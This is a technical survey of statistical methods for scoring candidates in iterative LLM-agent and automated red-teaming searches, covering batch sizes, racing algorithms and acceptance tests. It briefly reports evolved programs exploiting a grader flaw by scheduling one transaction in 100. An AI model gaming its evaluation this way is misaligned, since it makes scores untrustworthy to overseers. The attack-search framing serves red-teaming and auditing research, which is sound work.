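In *Evolution strategies for robust optimization*, Kruisselbrink (2012) ran two of these strategies on a simple bowl-shaped function with different amounts of noise. At first, progress was equally fast at every noise level. Then the strategies stopped short of the optimum, and with more noise they stopped earlier and farther away. Bäck and Hammel (1994) had already found in *Evolution strategies applied to perturbed objective functions* that noise does no harm until it reaches a threshold. In *Evolutionary algorithms in noisy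 environments*, Beyer (2000) showed that genetic algorithms also slow down under noise and end with a remaining error.

The search stalls because the solutions it compares become more alike while the noise stays the same, until selection is almost random. The table shows the same effect for an incumbent and a candidate that run on the same tasks and get different results on 30% of them. The calculation assumes normally distributed noise.

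| Candidate's true gain | Chance that it scores higher on 32 tasks | Tasks needed for an 84% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 99% | 7 |
| 10 points | 85% | 29 |
| 5 points | 70% | 119 |
| 2.5 points | 60% | 479 |

A search that scores each candidate on 32 tasks can detect large gains but is little better than chance at detecting small ones. A fixed number of tasks per candidate therefore suits a short search that starts from a rough agent, where the team expects large gains and plans to stop when they run out.

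### Raising the number as gains shrink

Each time the typical gain halves, the search needs about four times as many tasks to stay equally reliable. A 20-round search could, for example, start with 16 episodes per candidate and double that number every four rounds, ending at 256. This uses the same total number of episodes as running 99 per candidate in every round, but the standard error in the last four rounds is 38% lower.

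This is the better choice if the large gains come early, as they often did in Hu and Tang's loops. When Qwen3.5-4B improved a one-sentence instruction, the first round produced between 90% and 112% of the final gain. With the older Qwen2.5 models, the first round produced 38% to 54% of the final gain on question classification, which left more to find in later rounds.

Hu and Tang also tried a growing schedule, which raised the number of questions to keep the estimated reliability of the scores constant. Each round had 256 evaluations, enough to score four candidates on 64 questions each. Under the same acceptance rule, the growing schedule ended with a higher held-out gain than a fixed 64 questions in five of seven settings. The differences ranged from −2.5 to +4.6 points and averaged about 1 point. With only three runs per setting, this is weak evidence for the growing schedule.

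Hu and Tang's first version also shows a risk of using a search's own scores to tune it. After two rounds, its estimate of how much the candidates differed fell to zero, and it began accepting candidates that had scored lower than the incumbent. The held-out gain fell from a peak of 18.4 points to 5.8. Hu and Tang then stopped it from accepting lower-scoring candidates and capped the growth in the number of questions. A schedule set in advance can't fail this way, though it can be inefficient.

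### Letting the scores set the number

An adaptive schedule measures how unstable the scores are and adds episodes only when needed. *A Method for Handling Uncertainty in Evolutionary Optimization* (2009) does this for CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy that selects solutions by rank. The method scores a few solutions a second time and checks how far their ranks move. Each evaluation then takes more time if the ranks moved a lot and less if they hardly moved.

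The method does not assume any particular noise distribution, which is useful for attack searches with low success rates, where the scores are skewed. Arnold and Beyer (2006) point out in *A general noise model and its effects on evolution strategy performance* that most theory in this field assumes normally distributed noise.

In *Uncertainty Handling in Model Selection for Support Vector Machines*, Glasmachers and Igel used the method to choose settings for a type of classifier. They scored candidates on held-out examples, so part of the noise came from which examples were in the batch, as in an agent search. The method kept the search from settling too early and produced more accurate classifiers than searches without it.

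For agents, a simple version is to score all the candidates in a round twice, on separate batches, and correlate the two sets of scores. Under the model used earlier, this correlation equals the reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. With a true spread of 5 points and 32 episodes per score at a 50% success rate, it would be about 0.24.

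A single round of eight candidates is too small to measure the correlation, because the estimate has a standard error of about 0.36. A team would need to combine about ten rounds to bring that down to 0.11. The search can average the second batch with the first before choosing, so the second batch isn't wasted.

An adaptive schedule is most useful when the noise changes unpredictably. For example, an attack search's success rate may rise from 2% to 50%, which increases the standard error by a factor of 3.6 for the same number of episodes. For a short search with a steady success rate, an adaptive schedule is probably not worth the added complexity.

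A search can also add episodes only when two versions score close together. This saves effort on clear cases. But if the search checks the score after each batch and stops as soon as the candidate is ahead, the candidate gets several chances to win by luck, so the acceptance test has to account for the repeated checks.

### Scoring the incumbent again

The incumbent needs rescoring because every candidate in a round is compared with it and its stored score is usually too high. Arnold and Beyer suggest rescoring it occasionally. A simple extension is to run it in every round and pool the results.

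Suppose the incumbent was the best of four equally good candidates on 16 episodes, so its score is about 13 points too high on average. After three more batches of 16, the pooled score is only about 3 points too high. Leaving out the batch that got it chosen removes this bias at once. (A little bias remains, because an incumbent that has survived several rounds was probably also somewhat lucky in those.)

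Pooling also makes comparisons more precise. In Miller's example, where chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, suppose two equally good versions each run once on the same 16 tasks. The difference between their scores has a standard error of 14.4 points. If the incumbent has run four times on each task, the standard error falls to 11.4 points. It can't fall below 10.2 however often the incumbent runs, because the noise from the candidate's single run on each task remains.

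When each round has four candidates, rescoring the incumbent alongside them uses a fifth of the episodes. This is worthwhile because it removes an error that affects all four comparisons. With only one candidate per round, rescoring uses half the episodes, so it may be better to rescore the incumbent only every few rounds.

### The same tasks or new ones

Pooling works best if the tasks stay the same, but a search that always uses the same tasks can adapt to them. Drawing new tasks every round avoids this but risks drift.

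Hu and Tang's test of new questions against reused ones is the only direct comparison among these language-model searches, and reuse did better. But the test covered only one setting, and redrawing questions also changed which failures the proposer saw. The result is a reason not to redraw everything by default, but it doesn't show that reuse is generally better.

McAndrews used a compromise in later searches for code-writing programs, rotating through seven sets of problems, balanced for difficulty, from one generation to the next. All the programs in a generation ran on the same 25 problems. These included the two best programs from the previous generation, which were scored again on the new set.

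An auditing search could do something similar. AuditBench divides into four sets of 14 targets, each with one model per hidden behaviour. If the search used two or three sets in turn and kept the rest for testing, the test would use new models but still cover only the same hidden behaviours.

McAndrews recommends averaging three to five runs per candidate or setting the temperature to zero. Five runs on 25 problems take as much compute as one run on 125 problems, and the benchmark has 164, so using more problems would have given a more precise score. The one search at temperature zero produced a final program that solved an average of 89.8 problems at its normal temperatures, compared with 93.8 and 98.2 for the programs from the other two searches. One search per method is too few to be conclusive, but a program chosen at temperature zero may not be the best one at the temperature where it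 will run.

### Do larger batches produce better agents?

Larger batches make reported gains more accurate, but they do not guarantee a better final agent. Hu and Tang's pre-registered study tested both effects with three batch sizes, which required about 1,280, 5,120 and 20,480 evaluations per loop. The table shows the average held-out gain over eight loops.

| Task and model size | 16 questions | 64 questions | 256 questions |
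|---|---|---|---|
| Question classification, 1.5 billion parameters | 13.7 points | 18.5 points | 24.2 points |
| Question classification, 7 billion | 14.0 points | 19.8 points | 20.4 points |
| Bank customers' messages, 1.5 billion | −0.6 points | 0.0 points | −0.5 points |
| School maths, 1.5 billion | 1.5 points | −1.1 points | 3.1 points |

On question classification, using 256 questions instead of 16 improved the result by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. The larger model got nearly all of its gain from the increase from 16 to 64 questions. On the other two tasks, the loops found little to improve at any batch size. More questions can help a search recognize good edits only when the proposer produces them.

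These comparisons gave every loop the same number of candidates, so larger batches used more evaluations in total. With a fixed budget, a larger batch means the search can test fewer candidates, which may be why GEPA gained no more from 256 validation items than from 16.

That comparison leaves out the compute used to write candidates. GEPA called the model that rewrites instructions about 107 times per run with a 16-item set, but at most ten times with a 256-item set. If each rewrite takes a lot of compute, as it may when a coding agent edits a whole program, the smaller set loses some of its advantage.

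### Several searches or one long one

A team can also spend its budget on several independent searches and keep the best final agent. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for three methods that use a language model to evolve programs. They ran each method 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. From the logs, they calculated the expected best score for any number of runs of any length.

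No single way of splitting the budget between runs and iterations was best. On a scheduling task for language-model servers, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. The ranking of the methods also depended on the budget. On a task of planning cheap data transfers, EvoX came last of three methods when each had one run, but first when each could keep the best of 40 runs.

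Some of these optimal splits matter very little, though. On the server task, EvoX's expected score was 26.254 with one run and 26.256 with the best of 40 runs, so almost any split would have scored about the same.

Scoring on those two tasks is deterministic, so the top-scoring program of the 40 is the best one. In a noisy agent search, choosing among 40 final agents would bring back the winner's curse unless the search scored them on fresh episodes. More runs also give more chances to find a flaw in the grader. On a third task, two of one method's 40 runs exploited such a flaw by scheduling only one transaction out of 100, which raised the best score to more than four times any earlier result.

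Restarts are more useful when the final agents differ more in performance. In Hu and Tang's question-classification loops with 16 questions, the held-out gains had a standard deviation of about 8 points for the smaller model and 2 for the larger one. If the gains are normally distributed, the best of four such loops would gain about 22 points with the smaller model, compared with an average of 18.5 for one loop with 64 questions, which takes the same amount of search. With the larger model, the best of four would gain about 16 points, compared with 19.8 for the single loop.

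So restarts look better for the smaller model, and larger batches look better for the larger one. This assumes that the team can identify the best of the four, which takes further episodes. Eight loops also give only a rough estimate of the spread. A team that has already run a few searches can make the same calculation from its own results.

### More candidates or more episodes

Researchers have studied how to divide a round's budget between candidates and episodes since at least 1988, when Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette showed in *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments* that scoring many candidates roughly can sometimes make a search more efficient than scoring a few carefully. They supported this with a case study on aligning digital images. *Noisy fitness evaluation in genetic algorithms and the dynamics of learning* later showed that, for large problems and weak selection, a larger population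 can cancel the noise from small batches.

A larger population makes one lucky score matter less because the search keeps several survivors. It helps more if the search can combine them. Kruisselbrink's formulas for the bowl-shaped function imply that running four times as many episodes per solution halves the remaining loss. They also imply that using four times as many parents and offspring cuts the loss to a quarter, but only if the algorithm averages the parents' numbers to produce the next generation. Without averaging, the lower limit on the loss falls only by half.

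Nobody can average two agents' instructions this way. A model can merge ideas from several versions, but their errors may not cancel. The theory is therefore a weaker reason to rely on large populations in agent searches than in numerical searches.

The model of the winner's curse gives a more direct answer. If a round has *B* episodes for *K* candidates, each candidate gets *B* / *K* of them. With *s* as the true spread between candidates, κ as the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws and *v* as the variance of one episode, the winner's expected true lead over the average candidate is:

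true lead = κ × *s*² / √( *s*² + *vK* / *B* )

The table applies this to 256 episodes at a 50% success rate.

| Candidates × episodes | Spread of 2 points | Spread of 5 points | Spread of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 128 | 0.5 points | 2.1 points | 5.2 points |
| 4 × 64 | 0.6 points | 3.2 points | 8.7 points |
| 8 × 32 | 0.6 points | 3.5 points | 10.7 points |
| 16 × 16 | 0.6 points | 3.3 points | 11.0 points |
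| 32 × 8 | 0.5 points | 2.8 points | 10.2 points |

The best split between the number of candidates and the episodes per candidate is seldom extreme, and being off by a factor of two makes little difference. When the noise is much larger than the spread, about five candidates is best whatever the budget. For a spread of 5 points, AgenticRed's split of three candidates on 16 tasks each comes within about 10% of the best one, so rearranging those 48 episodes would gain almost nothing.

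Hu and Tang tried several ways of splitting 256 evaluations per round between candidates and questions. For the larger model, the splits with one candidate and with 16 candidates did worst, as the formula predicts. In an earlier test with the smaller model, eight candidates on 32 questions gained 24.2 points, compared with 13.9 to 16.7 for the other splits. But each split had only two or three runs, and the differences were within the variation between runs.

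When candidates take more of the budget to write, it is better to score each one on more episodes. If writing a candidate uses as much of the budget as 32 episodes, the best number in the middle column falls from eight to about four. Precision also matters more late in a search, when most edits do harm. The formula picks the best candidate in a round, but even that candidate may be worse than the incumbent.

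A reasonable rule is to start with about five candidates per round and measure the correlation between repeated scores over several rounds. Extra budget should go into more episodes per candidate while the correlation is below about 0.5, because the noise is then larger than the real differences, and into more candidates once it is above that. Under the model, and if writing candidates uses none of the budget, this rule comes within about 10% of the best split for spreads of 2 to 10 points and budgets up to about 4,000 episodes per round.

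## Racing: dropping weak candidates early

The splits above give every candidate in a round the same number of episodes, so a hopeless candidate gets as many as either of the two best. A race scores all the candidates on a few tasks, drops those doing badly, and uses the saved episodes on the rest. It repeats this until one candidate remains or the budget runs out.

Some racing methods limit the chance of dropping the best candidate and run as many episodes as needed to stay within that limit. Others fix the number of episodes and let the error rate vary.

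| Method | What happens to weak candidates | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding race | Dropped once a guaranteed bound puts them below the leader | Chance of dropping the best candidate |
| F-race and irace | Dropped once a statistical test finds them worse than the leader | Error rate of each test, and a maximum budget |
| Successive halving | The lower half drops out each round | Budget |
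| Optimal computing budget allocation | They stay in but get fewer episodes | Usually the budget |

### Hoeffding races

Maron and Moore (1994), in *Hoeffding Races*, wanted to choose among many prediction models without testing each one on all the data. Applied to agents, their procedure has four steps:

1. Run every remaining candidate on the next randomly drawn task.
2. Calculate an interval around each candidate's success rate.
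3. Drop every candidate whose upper limit is below the highest lower limit.
4. Repeat until one candidate is left or the tasks run out.

The interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any scores between 0 and 1, however they are distributed. After *n* episodes, the true success rate is within ε of the measured one, except with a probability of at most δ:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2*n* )

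Suppose a team has 16 candidates and accepts a 5% total chance of error. Each candidate then gets δ = 0.05/16, and after 16 episodes ε is 45 percentage points. To be dropped, a candidate must trail the leader by 90 points, for example by failing every episode while the leader succeeds in 15 of 16.

Even that interval is too narrow, because the race checks the scores repeatedly and each check adds a chance of error. Maron and Moore also divide the allowed error by the number of checks. With a check after each of 64 tasks, ε at 16 episodes is 58 points, so no result could eliminate a candidate.

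The main problem is that there are too few episodes, although the bound is also cautious. With the same δ, even an ordinary normal interval would extend 37 points either side. A Hoeffding race needs about 1,300 episodes per candidate to drop one that trails by 10 points, even without correcting for repeated checks.

Hoeffding races work better with large data sets and candidates that differ a lot. In Maron and Moore's experiments, each race began with 95 or more models. On a robot-control problem, the race needed 83% fewer evaluations than testing every model on every data point, and left six models. On a problem about pool shots, where most models were about equally good, it saved only 10% and left 75. In every case, the survivors included the model that would have won under full testing.

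### F-race and irace

*A Racing Algorithm for Configuring Metaheuristics* (Birattari, Stützle and colleagues, 2002) introduced F-race, which is designed to drop candidates sooner. F-race runs every surviving candidate on the same new task and ranks their results within that task. It then applies the Friedman test, which checks whether some candidates rank consistently higher than others. If the test finds a difference, F-race compares the leader with each other candidate and drops those that are significantly worse.

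F-race ranks candidates within each task, which removes the effect of task difficulty, just as the earlier paired comparisons do. It works less well with success-or-failure scores, because candidates with the same result on a task tie. A task that every candidate fails doesn't help distinguish them.

Birattari and colleagues tested the method on 256 versions of a program that plans short routes between cities. Each race was limited to 1,280 runs, enough to try every version on five problems. They compared F-race with two races that used paired t-tests, one with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error by the number of comparisons.

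| Race | Versions left at the end | Problems each survivor had run on |
|---|---|---|
| F-race | 7.9 | 77.9 |
| t-test, no correction | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| t-test, Bonferroni correction | 253.8 | 5.0 |

The corrected race was so strict that it eliminated only about two versions before the budget ran out. F-race chose versions that did better on new problems than those chosen by either competing method. The researchers could not distinguish F-race's choices from those of a method that used about 16 times as many runs to test all 256 versions on as many problems as F-race had used.

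F-race narrows the field quickly by testing after every task, but it controls the error rate only for each test, so the chance of wrongly dropping the best candidate at some point is higher than that rate. Each route also had a length, which contains more information than a success or failure, so an attack search will probably narrow its field more slowly.

The program irace searches by running a series of races. As *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) explains, it races a random set of candidates, uses the survivors to generate new ones, and races those. An agent search could do the same by having a model write new versions from the survivors. *The irace package* (2016) added an elitist rule, which ensures that the candidates irace returns are also the ones it has tested on the most tasks, so a new candidate can't win by getting lucky on a few tasks.

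By default, irace first tests for differences between candidates after five tasks. *The irace Package* (López-Ibáñez, Pérez Cáceres and colleagues, 2025), the program's user guide, suggests waiting longer, for example until ten tasks, if different candidates do well on different kinds of task. It also recommends the t-test over the Friedman test when the aim is the best average result, as it is with a success rate.

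For tasks that fall into known classes, the guide advises having irace group them into blocks with one task from each class and drop candidates only after a complete block. In AuditBench, a block would be 14 targets, one for each hidden behaviour. A candidate then wouldn't be dropped because the first few targets all had a behaviour it detects poorly. By default, irace runs five blocks before its first test, which would take 70 targets. AuditBench has 56, so a team would have to lower that setting.

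### Successive halving

*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) gives one algorithm for a target error rate and another for a fixed budget. The fixed-budget algorithm, now usually called successive halving, needs no statistical test. It divides the budget equally between rounds. Each round splits its share equally between the remaining candidates, then drops the lower-scoring half.

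With *B* episodes and *n* candidates at the start, Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, give each of the *m* candidates still in the race this many new episodes, rounded down (log₂ *n* is rounded up if necessary):

*B* / ( *m* × log₂ *n* )

For 16 candidates and 1,024 episodes, this gives four rounds of 256 episodes:

| Round | Candidates | New episodes each | Total episodes each |
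|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 32 | 48 |
| 3 | 4 | 64 | 112 |
| 4 | 2 | 128 | 240 |

The two finalists have 240 episodes each, compared with 64 under equal allocation. At success rates around 50%, this reduces the standard error of the difference between them from 8.8 to 4.6 percentage points.

If one candidate has a success rate of 60% and the other 15 have 50%, equal allocation has about a 46% chance of picking the best one, under a normal approximation. Racing raises that chance to roughly 60% with the same budget.

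Jamieson and Talwalkar used successive halving to choose settings for machine-learning programs and typically reached similar accuracy about ten times faster than standard methods. They compared partly trained models that were still improving, so the main problem was predicting which would end up best. An agent's success rate doesn't improve with more episodes, so the speed-up may not carry over.

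A team that doesn't know what budget it needs can run the race with a small one, then double it and continue if the result is still unclear. Reusing the earlier episodes keeps the total to at most twice the budget that would have been enough. But stopping as soon as the leading candidate looks good enough would again favour lucky candidates.

### Optimal computing budget allocation

Successive halving gives all the survivors of a round the same number of episodes, even if one is far behind. In *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation (OCBA) for Efficient Simulation-based Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Chun-Hung Chen describes a method that gives more runs to the candidates most likely to change the decision. It can be used to get the best decision from a fixed budget or to reach a chosen level of reliability with as few runs as possible.

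The method first runs a small batch for every candidate and estimates its average score and standard deviation. From these it calculates how to divide a slightly larger total, runs the missing episodes, and repeats until the budget is spent. In the standard formula, which Chen and three co-authors derived in 2000, a candidate *i* that trails the leader by *dᵢ* and has a standard deviation of σ*ᵢ* gets episodes in proportion to:

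*N*ᵢ ∝ ( σᵢ / *d*ᵢ )²

The leader *b* gets:

*N*_b = σ_b × √( sum of *N*ᵢ² / σᵢ² over the other candidates )

If two candidates trail the leader by 5 and 10 points and all three have equally noisy scores, the closer one gets four times as many episodes as the other. The leader gets 45% of the total, the closer rival 44% and the weakest candidate 11%. Since no candidate is dropped permanently, one with an unlucky start can recover if its rivals' scores fall.

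Chen reports that the method can match the quality of equal allocation with a tenth of the simulation effort. However, the formula uses estimated differences in place of the true ones. If two candidates each have a true success rate of 50%, their measured rates after 16 episodes each will differ by 10 points or more over half the time, so early allocations are partly random. A candidate with no successes has an estimated standard deviation of zero, so under the formula it would get no more episodes. Against a well-defended target, a team would need to set a minimum number of episodes per candidate.

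The formula also assumes the candidates' errors are independent, which they are not if all candidates run on the same tasks. Chen lists a 2007 extension for correlated scores. For a search with 16 candidates, successive halving is much simpler and probably good enough.

### EvalAlloc: a race after the search

In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a race in this kind of search. Two existing search systems, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve, each proposed 80 new scaffolds (another word for harnesses) per run, with 300 tasks available for scoring. Their method, EvalAlloc, gives most candidates only a small evaluation during the search and saves part of the evaluation budget for a race at the end.

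The first ten candidates run on all 300 tasks. EvalAlloc then picks a shared core of 54 informative tasks, on which some candidates succeed and others fail. Every later candidate runs on this core and six other tasks. The core tasks are not typical, so a raw score on them would not be comparable with the first ten candidates' scores. Instead, a statistical model fitted to the first ten candidates' results predicts how each new candidate would do on the other 240 tasks. This stage takes 30% of the evaluations that full scoring would need.

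After the search, all the working candidates enter a four-round race. The rounds use 30, 60, 120 and 300 tasks, and leave 30, 15, 8 and 1 candidates respectively. EvalAlloc reuses existing results and runs only the missing evaluations. Actual results on all 300 tasks decide the last round, so the winner doesn't depend on predictions.

The table shows the success rates or average scores on new tasks, in percent, for EvalAlloc and for scoring every candidate on all 300 tasks. Each figure is an average over three runs.

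| Benchmark | ShinkaEvolve, full scoring | ShinkaEvolve, EvalAlloc | AdaEvolve, full scoring | AdaEvolve, EvalAlloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 88.3 | 89.1 | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| HotpotQA (questions across documents) | 71.3 | 74.1 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 72.7 | 72.8 | 77.3 | 78.4 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 46.6 | 47.4 | 45.2 | 47.2 |
| Average | 69.7 | 70.8 | 70.9 | 72.3 |
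| Share of possible evaluations used | 84% | 44% | 99% | 46% |

(Full scoring used less than 100% because broken programs cost nothing to evaluate.)

EvalAlloc scored higher than full scoring in all eight comparisons, though the difference was negligible on HoVer with ShinkaEvolve and on DROP with AdaEvolve. Its average advantage was 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.2 points given the variation between runs. The results are therefore good evidence that EvalAlloc can produce agents of similar quality with half the evaluations, but weak evidence that its agents are better.

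With ShinkaEvolve, EvalAlloc used 52% as many evaluations as full scoring but 65% as many tokens. Better candidates tended to use more tokens per task, and a race runs them more often. A red team that pays by the token should budget for a smaller saving than the drop in evaluations.

Luo and colleagues also tried a simple race during the search, which ran each candidate on 20% of the tasks and fully evaluated only the most promising. The race averaged 69.5% with ShinkaEvolve and 70.1% with AdaEvolve, slightly below EvalAlloc, and cost somewhat more. It did slightly better than EvalAlloc on HoVer with both systems.

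They then removed parts of EvalAlloc to see which ones helped. Replacing the informative tasks with random ones lowered ShinkaEvolve's average by 2.9 points, about two standard errors. Leaving out the final race lowered it by 1.7 points. That comparison used the same search runs for both versions, and the score fell on all four benchmarks. Removing the prediction model lowered the average by 1.2 points but raised the scores on DROP and IFBench, so its value is less clear.

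A final race is most useful when the search has had little feedback. When ShinkaEvolve ran with no scores during the search, its last working program averaged 50.4%. Using a race to choose from the same kind of unguided pool raised the average to 67.8%, with 22% of the possible evaluations. When the search used full scoring, a final race could improve the result only a little.

### Choosing between close candidates

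Luo and colleagues tested the scoring itself by replaying 24 searches in which every candidate had run on all 300 tasks. They applied different scoring methods to the results for only 60 tasks per candidate after the first ten. They then counted how often each method correctly ordered pairs of candidates whose full scores differed by at most 3 points.

| Tasks for each candidate | Close pairs in the right order |
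|---|---|
| Informative and shared | 73% |
| Informative, not shared | 67% |
| Random and shared | 65% |
| Random, drawn separately | 63% |

(All four methods used the prediction model. With raw scores, the informative shared tasks ordered 70% of the pairs correctly.)

In contrast to these results, Zeng and colleagues found that common selection rules did no better than a coin toss, but their rules used one or two episodes per candidate, compared with 60 here. Luo and colleagues also ran the agent at temperature zero, which removes much of the variation between repeats, whereas Zeng and colleagues' agents often got different results on the same task. Large true differences between candidates don't explain the better result, since Luo and colleagues' pairs were at most 3 points apart.

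The two experiments also define the right order differently. Zeng and colleagues judged each choice on episodes that the rule had not used. In the replays, the 60 results are among the 300 that determine the right order. If two candidates were equally good in general and differed on these 300 tasks only by chance, a random 60 of the 300 would still put them in the same order as the full set about 65% of the time, or somewhat less for close pairs. The researchers measured about the same level of agreement for shared random tasks, so it could occur without any real difference between candidates.

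The 73% therefore measures how well 60 tasks predict the result on a particular set of 300. The chance of picking the candidate that is better on new tasks is probably lower. If two versions get different results on 30% of tasks, a true 3-point lead shows up only 66% of the time on 60 new tasks.

Choosing informative tasks could help an attack search, because episodes on tasks where every candidate fails don't help rank the candidates. But it is riskier when results vary between repeats. EvalAlloc prioritizes tasks on which about half the candidates succeed, so it would also prioritize a task on which every candidate has the same 50% chance of success, even though the differences in results there are pure noise. Running the starting agent repeatedly would expose such tasks, because the agent would succeed on some runs and fail on others.

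### Where a race can go wrong

A race needs several finished candidates to compare, but many searches produce them one at a time, each based on the results of the last. Such a search can have the model write a batch before scoring any of them, or race all its past candidates at the end, as EvalAlloc does. Racing a batch helps only if the candidates really differ.

The biggest risk is dropping the best candidate after an unlucky first round. In the example with one candidate at 60% and 15 at 50%, the best candidate has a 22% chance of being in the lower half after 16 episodes each, and it can't return in a later round. Running 32 episodes each in the first round reduces this chance to 14% but uses half the budget. Running every candidate on the same 16 tasks needs no extra episodes and reduces the chance from 22% to about 18%, if the tasks vary in difficulty as in Miller's example.

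This weakness is worse in AgenticRed, because only one of its three candidates reaches the larger evaluation. If two candidates reached that stage, the larger evaluation could correct a wrong early choice.

Early rounds are even less reliable when successes are rare. If 16 attackers each succeed 2% of the time, about 12 of them will have no successes after 16 episodes each. Successive halving keeps eight, so a tie-break would decide three or four of the survivors. Against such a target, a race needs a longer first round or a finer score.

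The incumbent should enter the race too, with new episodes instead of its stored score, because even the best candidate may be worse.

The winner's score is still too high. If all 16 candidates in the example had a true success rate of 50%, the winner's score over its 240 episodes would be about 4 points too high on average, compared with 11 under equal allocation. The race reduces the bias because the finalists run on more episodes, but it doesn't remove it, because the 240 include the early episodes whose lucky results kept the winner in. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) combines early dropping with a statistical correction and reports an almost unbiased score for the chosen model. Without a correction, a team should use the scores from a race only to choose the winner, then measure the winner again on new episodes.

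## Deciding whether a new version replaces the old one

After scoring a candidate, a search has to decide whether to replace the incumbent with it. The rules below can all use the same data, which come from running both versions on the same tasks and counting the candidate's wins (tasks where only the candidate succeeds) and losses (tasks where only the incumbent succeeds).

| Rule | Procedure |
|---|---|
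| Keep the higher | Accept if there are more wins than losses. |
| Fixed margin | Set a minimum gain before the search. Accept if the measured gain reaches it. |
| Exact paired test (McNemar) | Toss an imaginary fair coin once for each win or loss. Accept if it would give at least this many wins less than 5% of the time. |
| Betting test (PACE) | Start with a wealth of 1. Multiply it by 1.5 for each win and by 0.5 for each loss. Accept as soon as it reaches 20, and reject if the tasks run out first. |
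| Select, then confirm | Pick the best candidate on half of the tasks. Accept it if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. |
| Bayesian threshold | Estimate how good proposals usually are. Accept if the candidate's expected true gain, given that estimate and its score, is above zero. |

A candidate passes the exact test with five wins and no losses, because a fair coin gives five heads in a row only 3.1% of the time. It fails with five wins and three losses, because a fair coin gives at least five heads in eight tosses 36% of the time. In SAGE, Wang and colleagues add two rules to this test. A loss can count for more than a win, and a candidate may break only a limited share of the tasks that the incumbent solves.

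Splitting the tasks in half can also help when there is only one candidate. *Masked Erosion* (2026) analyses a rule that accepts a candidate if it is no worse on either half and better on at least one. This rule accepts an unchanged copy of the incumbent at most a third of the time, compared with just under half the time for the keep-the-higher rule.

### A threshold that depends on the proposer

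The Bayesian rule uses the shrinkage formula from the discussion of the winner's curse. Let μ be the average true effect of an edit, *s* the spread of those effects and *e* the standard error of the measured gain. For a single candidate, Hu and Tang show that the expected true gain is above zero when:

measured gain > −μ × *e*² / *s*²

If the average edit has no effect, the threshold is zero, and keeping the higher scorer is the best rule for a single decision. If the average edit does harm, the threshold rises with the noise. Suppose edits lower the success rate by 5 points on average, with a spread of 5 points, and the two versions disagree on 30% of tasks. The threshold is then 2.3 points with 256 tasks, 9.4 with 64 and 37.5 with 16. With 16 tasks, a candidate can hardly ever reach the threshold, because it would need at least six more wins than losses and the versions would disagree on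 only about five tasks.

It is hard to know μ and *s*. Hu and Tang estimated them from pilot searches in which they also scored every candidate on 600 held-out questions. They used separate values for the first round and later rounds because the first rewrite of a crude instruction often helps. For their larger model on question classification, rewrites had an average effect of +4.9 points in the first round and −7.2 afterwards.

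### How strict each rule is

The next table gives the approximate chance that each rule accepts a single candidate after 64 fresh tasks, assuming the two versions disagree on 30% of those tasks. The Bayesian row uses the 9.4-point threshold.

| Rule | Equally good | 10 points better | 20 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the higher | 45% | 91% | over 99% |
| Confirm on 32 of the tasks | 44% | 81% | 98% |
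| Margin of one standard error | 15% | 67% | 98% |
| Bayesian threshold | 7% | 49% | 94% |
| Exact paired test | 3% | 34% | 90% |
| PACE | 2% | 24% | 80% |

All the rules accept most candidates that are 20 points better than the old version. For smaller gains, rules that accept fewer useless edits also reject more good ones, and only testing on more tasks can reduce both errors at once.

Confirmation looks pointless here because there is only one candidate. With four equally good candidates, the top scorer appears to beat the incumbent in nearly 80% of rounds but passes a fresh half of the tasks only 44% of the time.

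### Why the betting test allows repeated looks

The exact paired test keeps false acceptances below 5% only if the search runs it once, after a number of tasks fixed in advance. If the search ran the test after each of the first 16 wins and losses and stopped as soon as the candidate passed, it would accept an equally good candidate nearly 9% of the time.

Shawn designed PACE to avoid this problem. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each win or loss is at best a fair coin toss, which multiplies the wealth by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average of those two numbers is 1, so the expected wealth never rises above its starting value, no matter when the search stops.

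Let *P* be the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20. A search that stops at that moment ends with an expected wealth of at least 20 × *P*. The expected wealth cannot exceed 1, so *P* is at most 1/20, or 5%. This is a case of Ville's inequality, a standard result about fair games. The search can therefore check after every task and accept a clearly better candidate early. A rejected candidate normally uses the whole batch, though the search could stop once winning every remaining task would not bring the wealth to 20.

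### How many tasks the betting test needs

Seven wins in a row bring the wealth to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so a candidate needs at least eight wins, or ten if it loses once. On 16 tasks with a 30% disagreement rate, even a candidate that won every disagreement, for a gain of 30 points, would be accepted only 7% of the time.

A candidate that is 10 points better wins two thirds of the disagreements. Each win or loss then raises the logarithm of the wealth by this much on average:

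⅔ × ln 1.5 + ⅓ × ln 0.5 = 0.039

The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so acceptance takes an average of about 76 wins and losses, or roughly 250 tasks. That requires 250 episodes for the candidate and another 250 for the incumbent, unless the search already has the incumbent's results. About 30% of such candidates would need more tasks than that.

PACE bets half of its wealth each time, which is too much for a gain of this size. A bet of one third, which multiplies the wealth by 1.33 or 0.67, reduces the average to about 175 tasks.

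The large bet can prevent a candidate with a smaller gain from ever being accepted. If a candidate wins less than 63% of the disagreements, its wealth tends to shrink over time. When the two versions disagree on 30% of tasks, this happens for any true gain below about 8 points. A candidate that is 5 points better has only about a 30% chance of being accepted, no matter how many tasks it runs on. With a bet of one sixth, it would pass after about 720 tasks on average.

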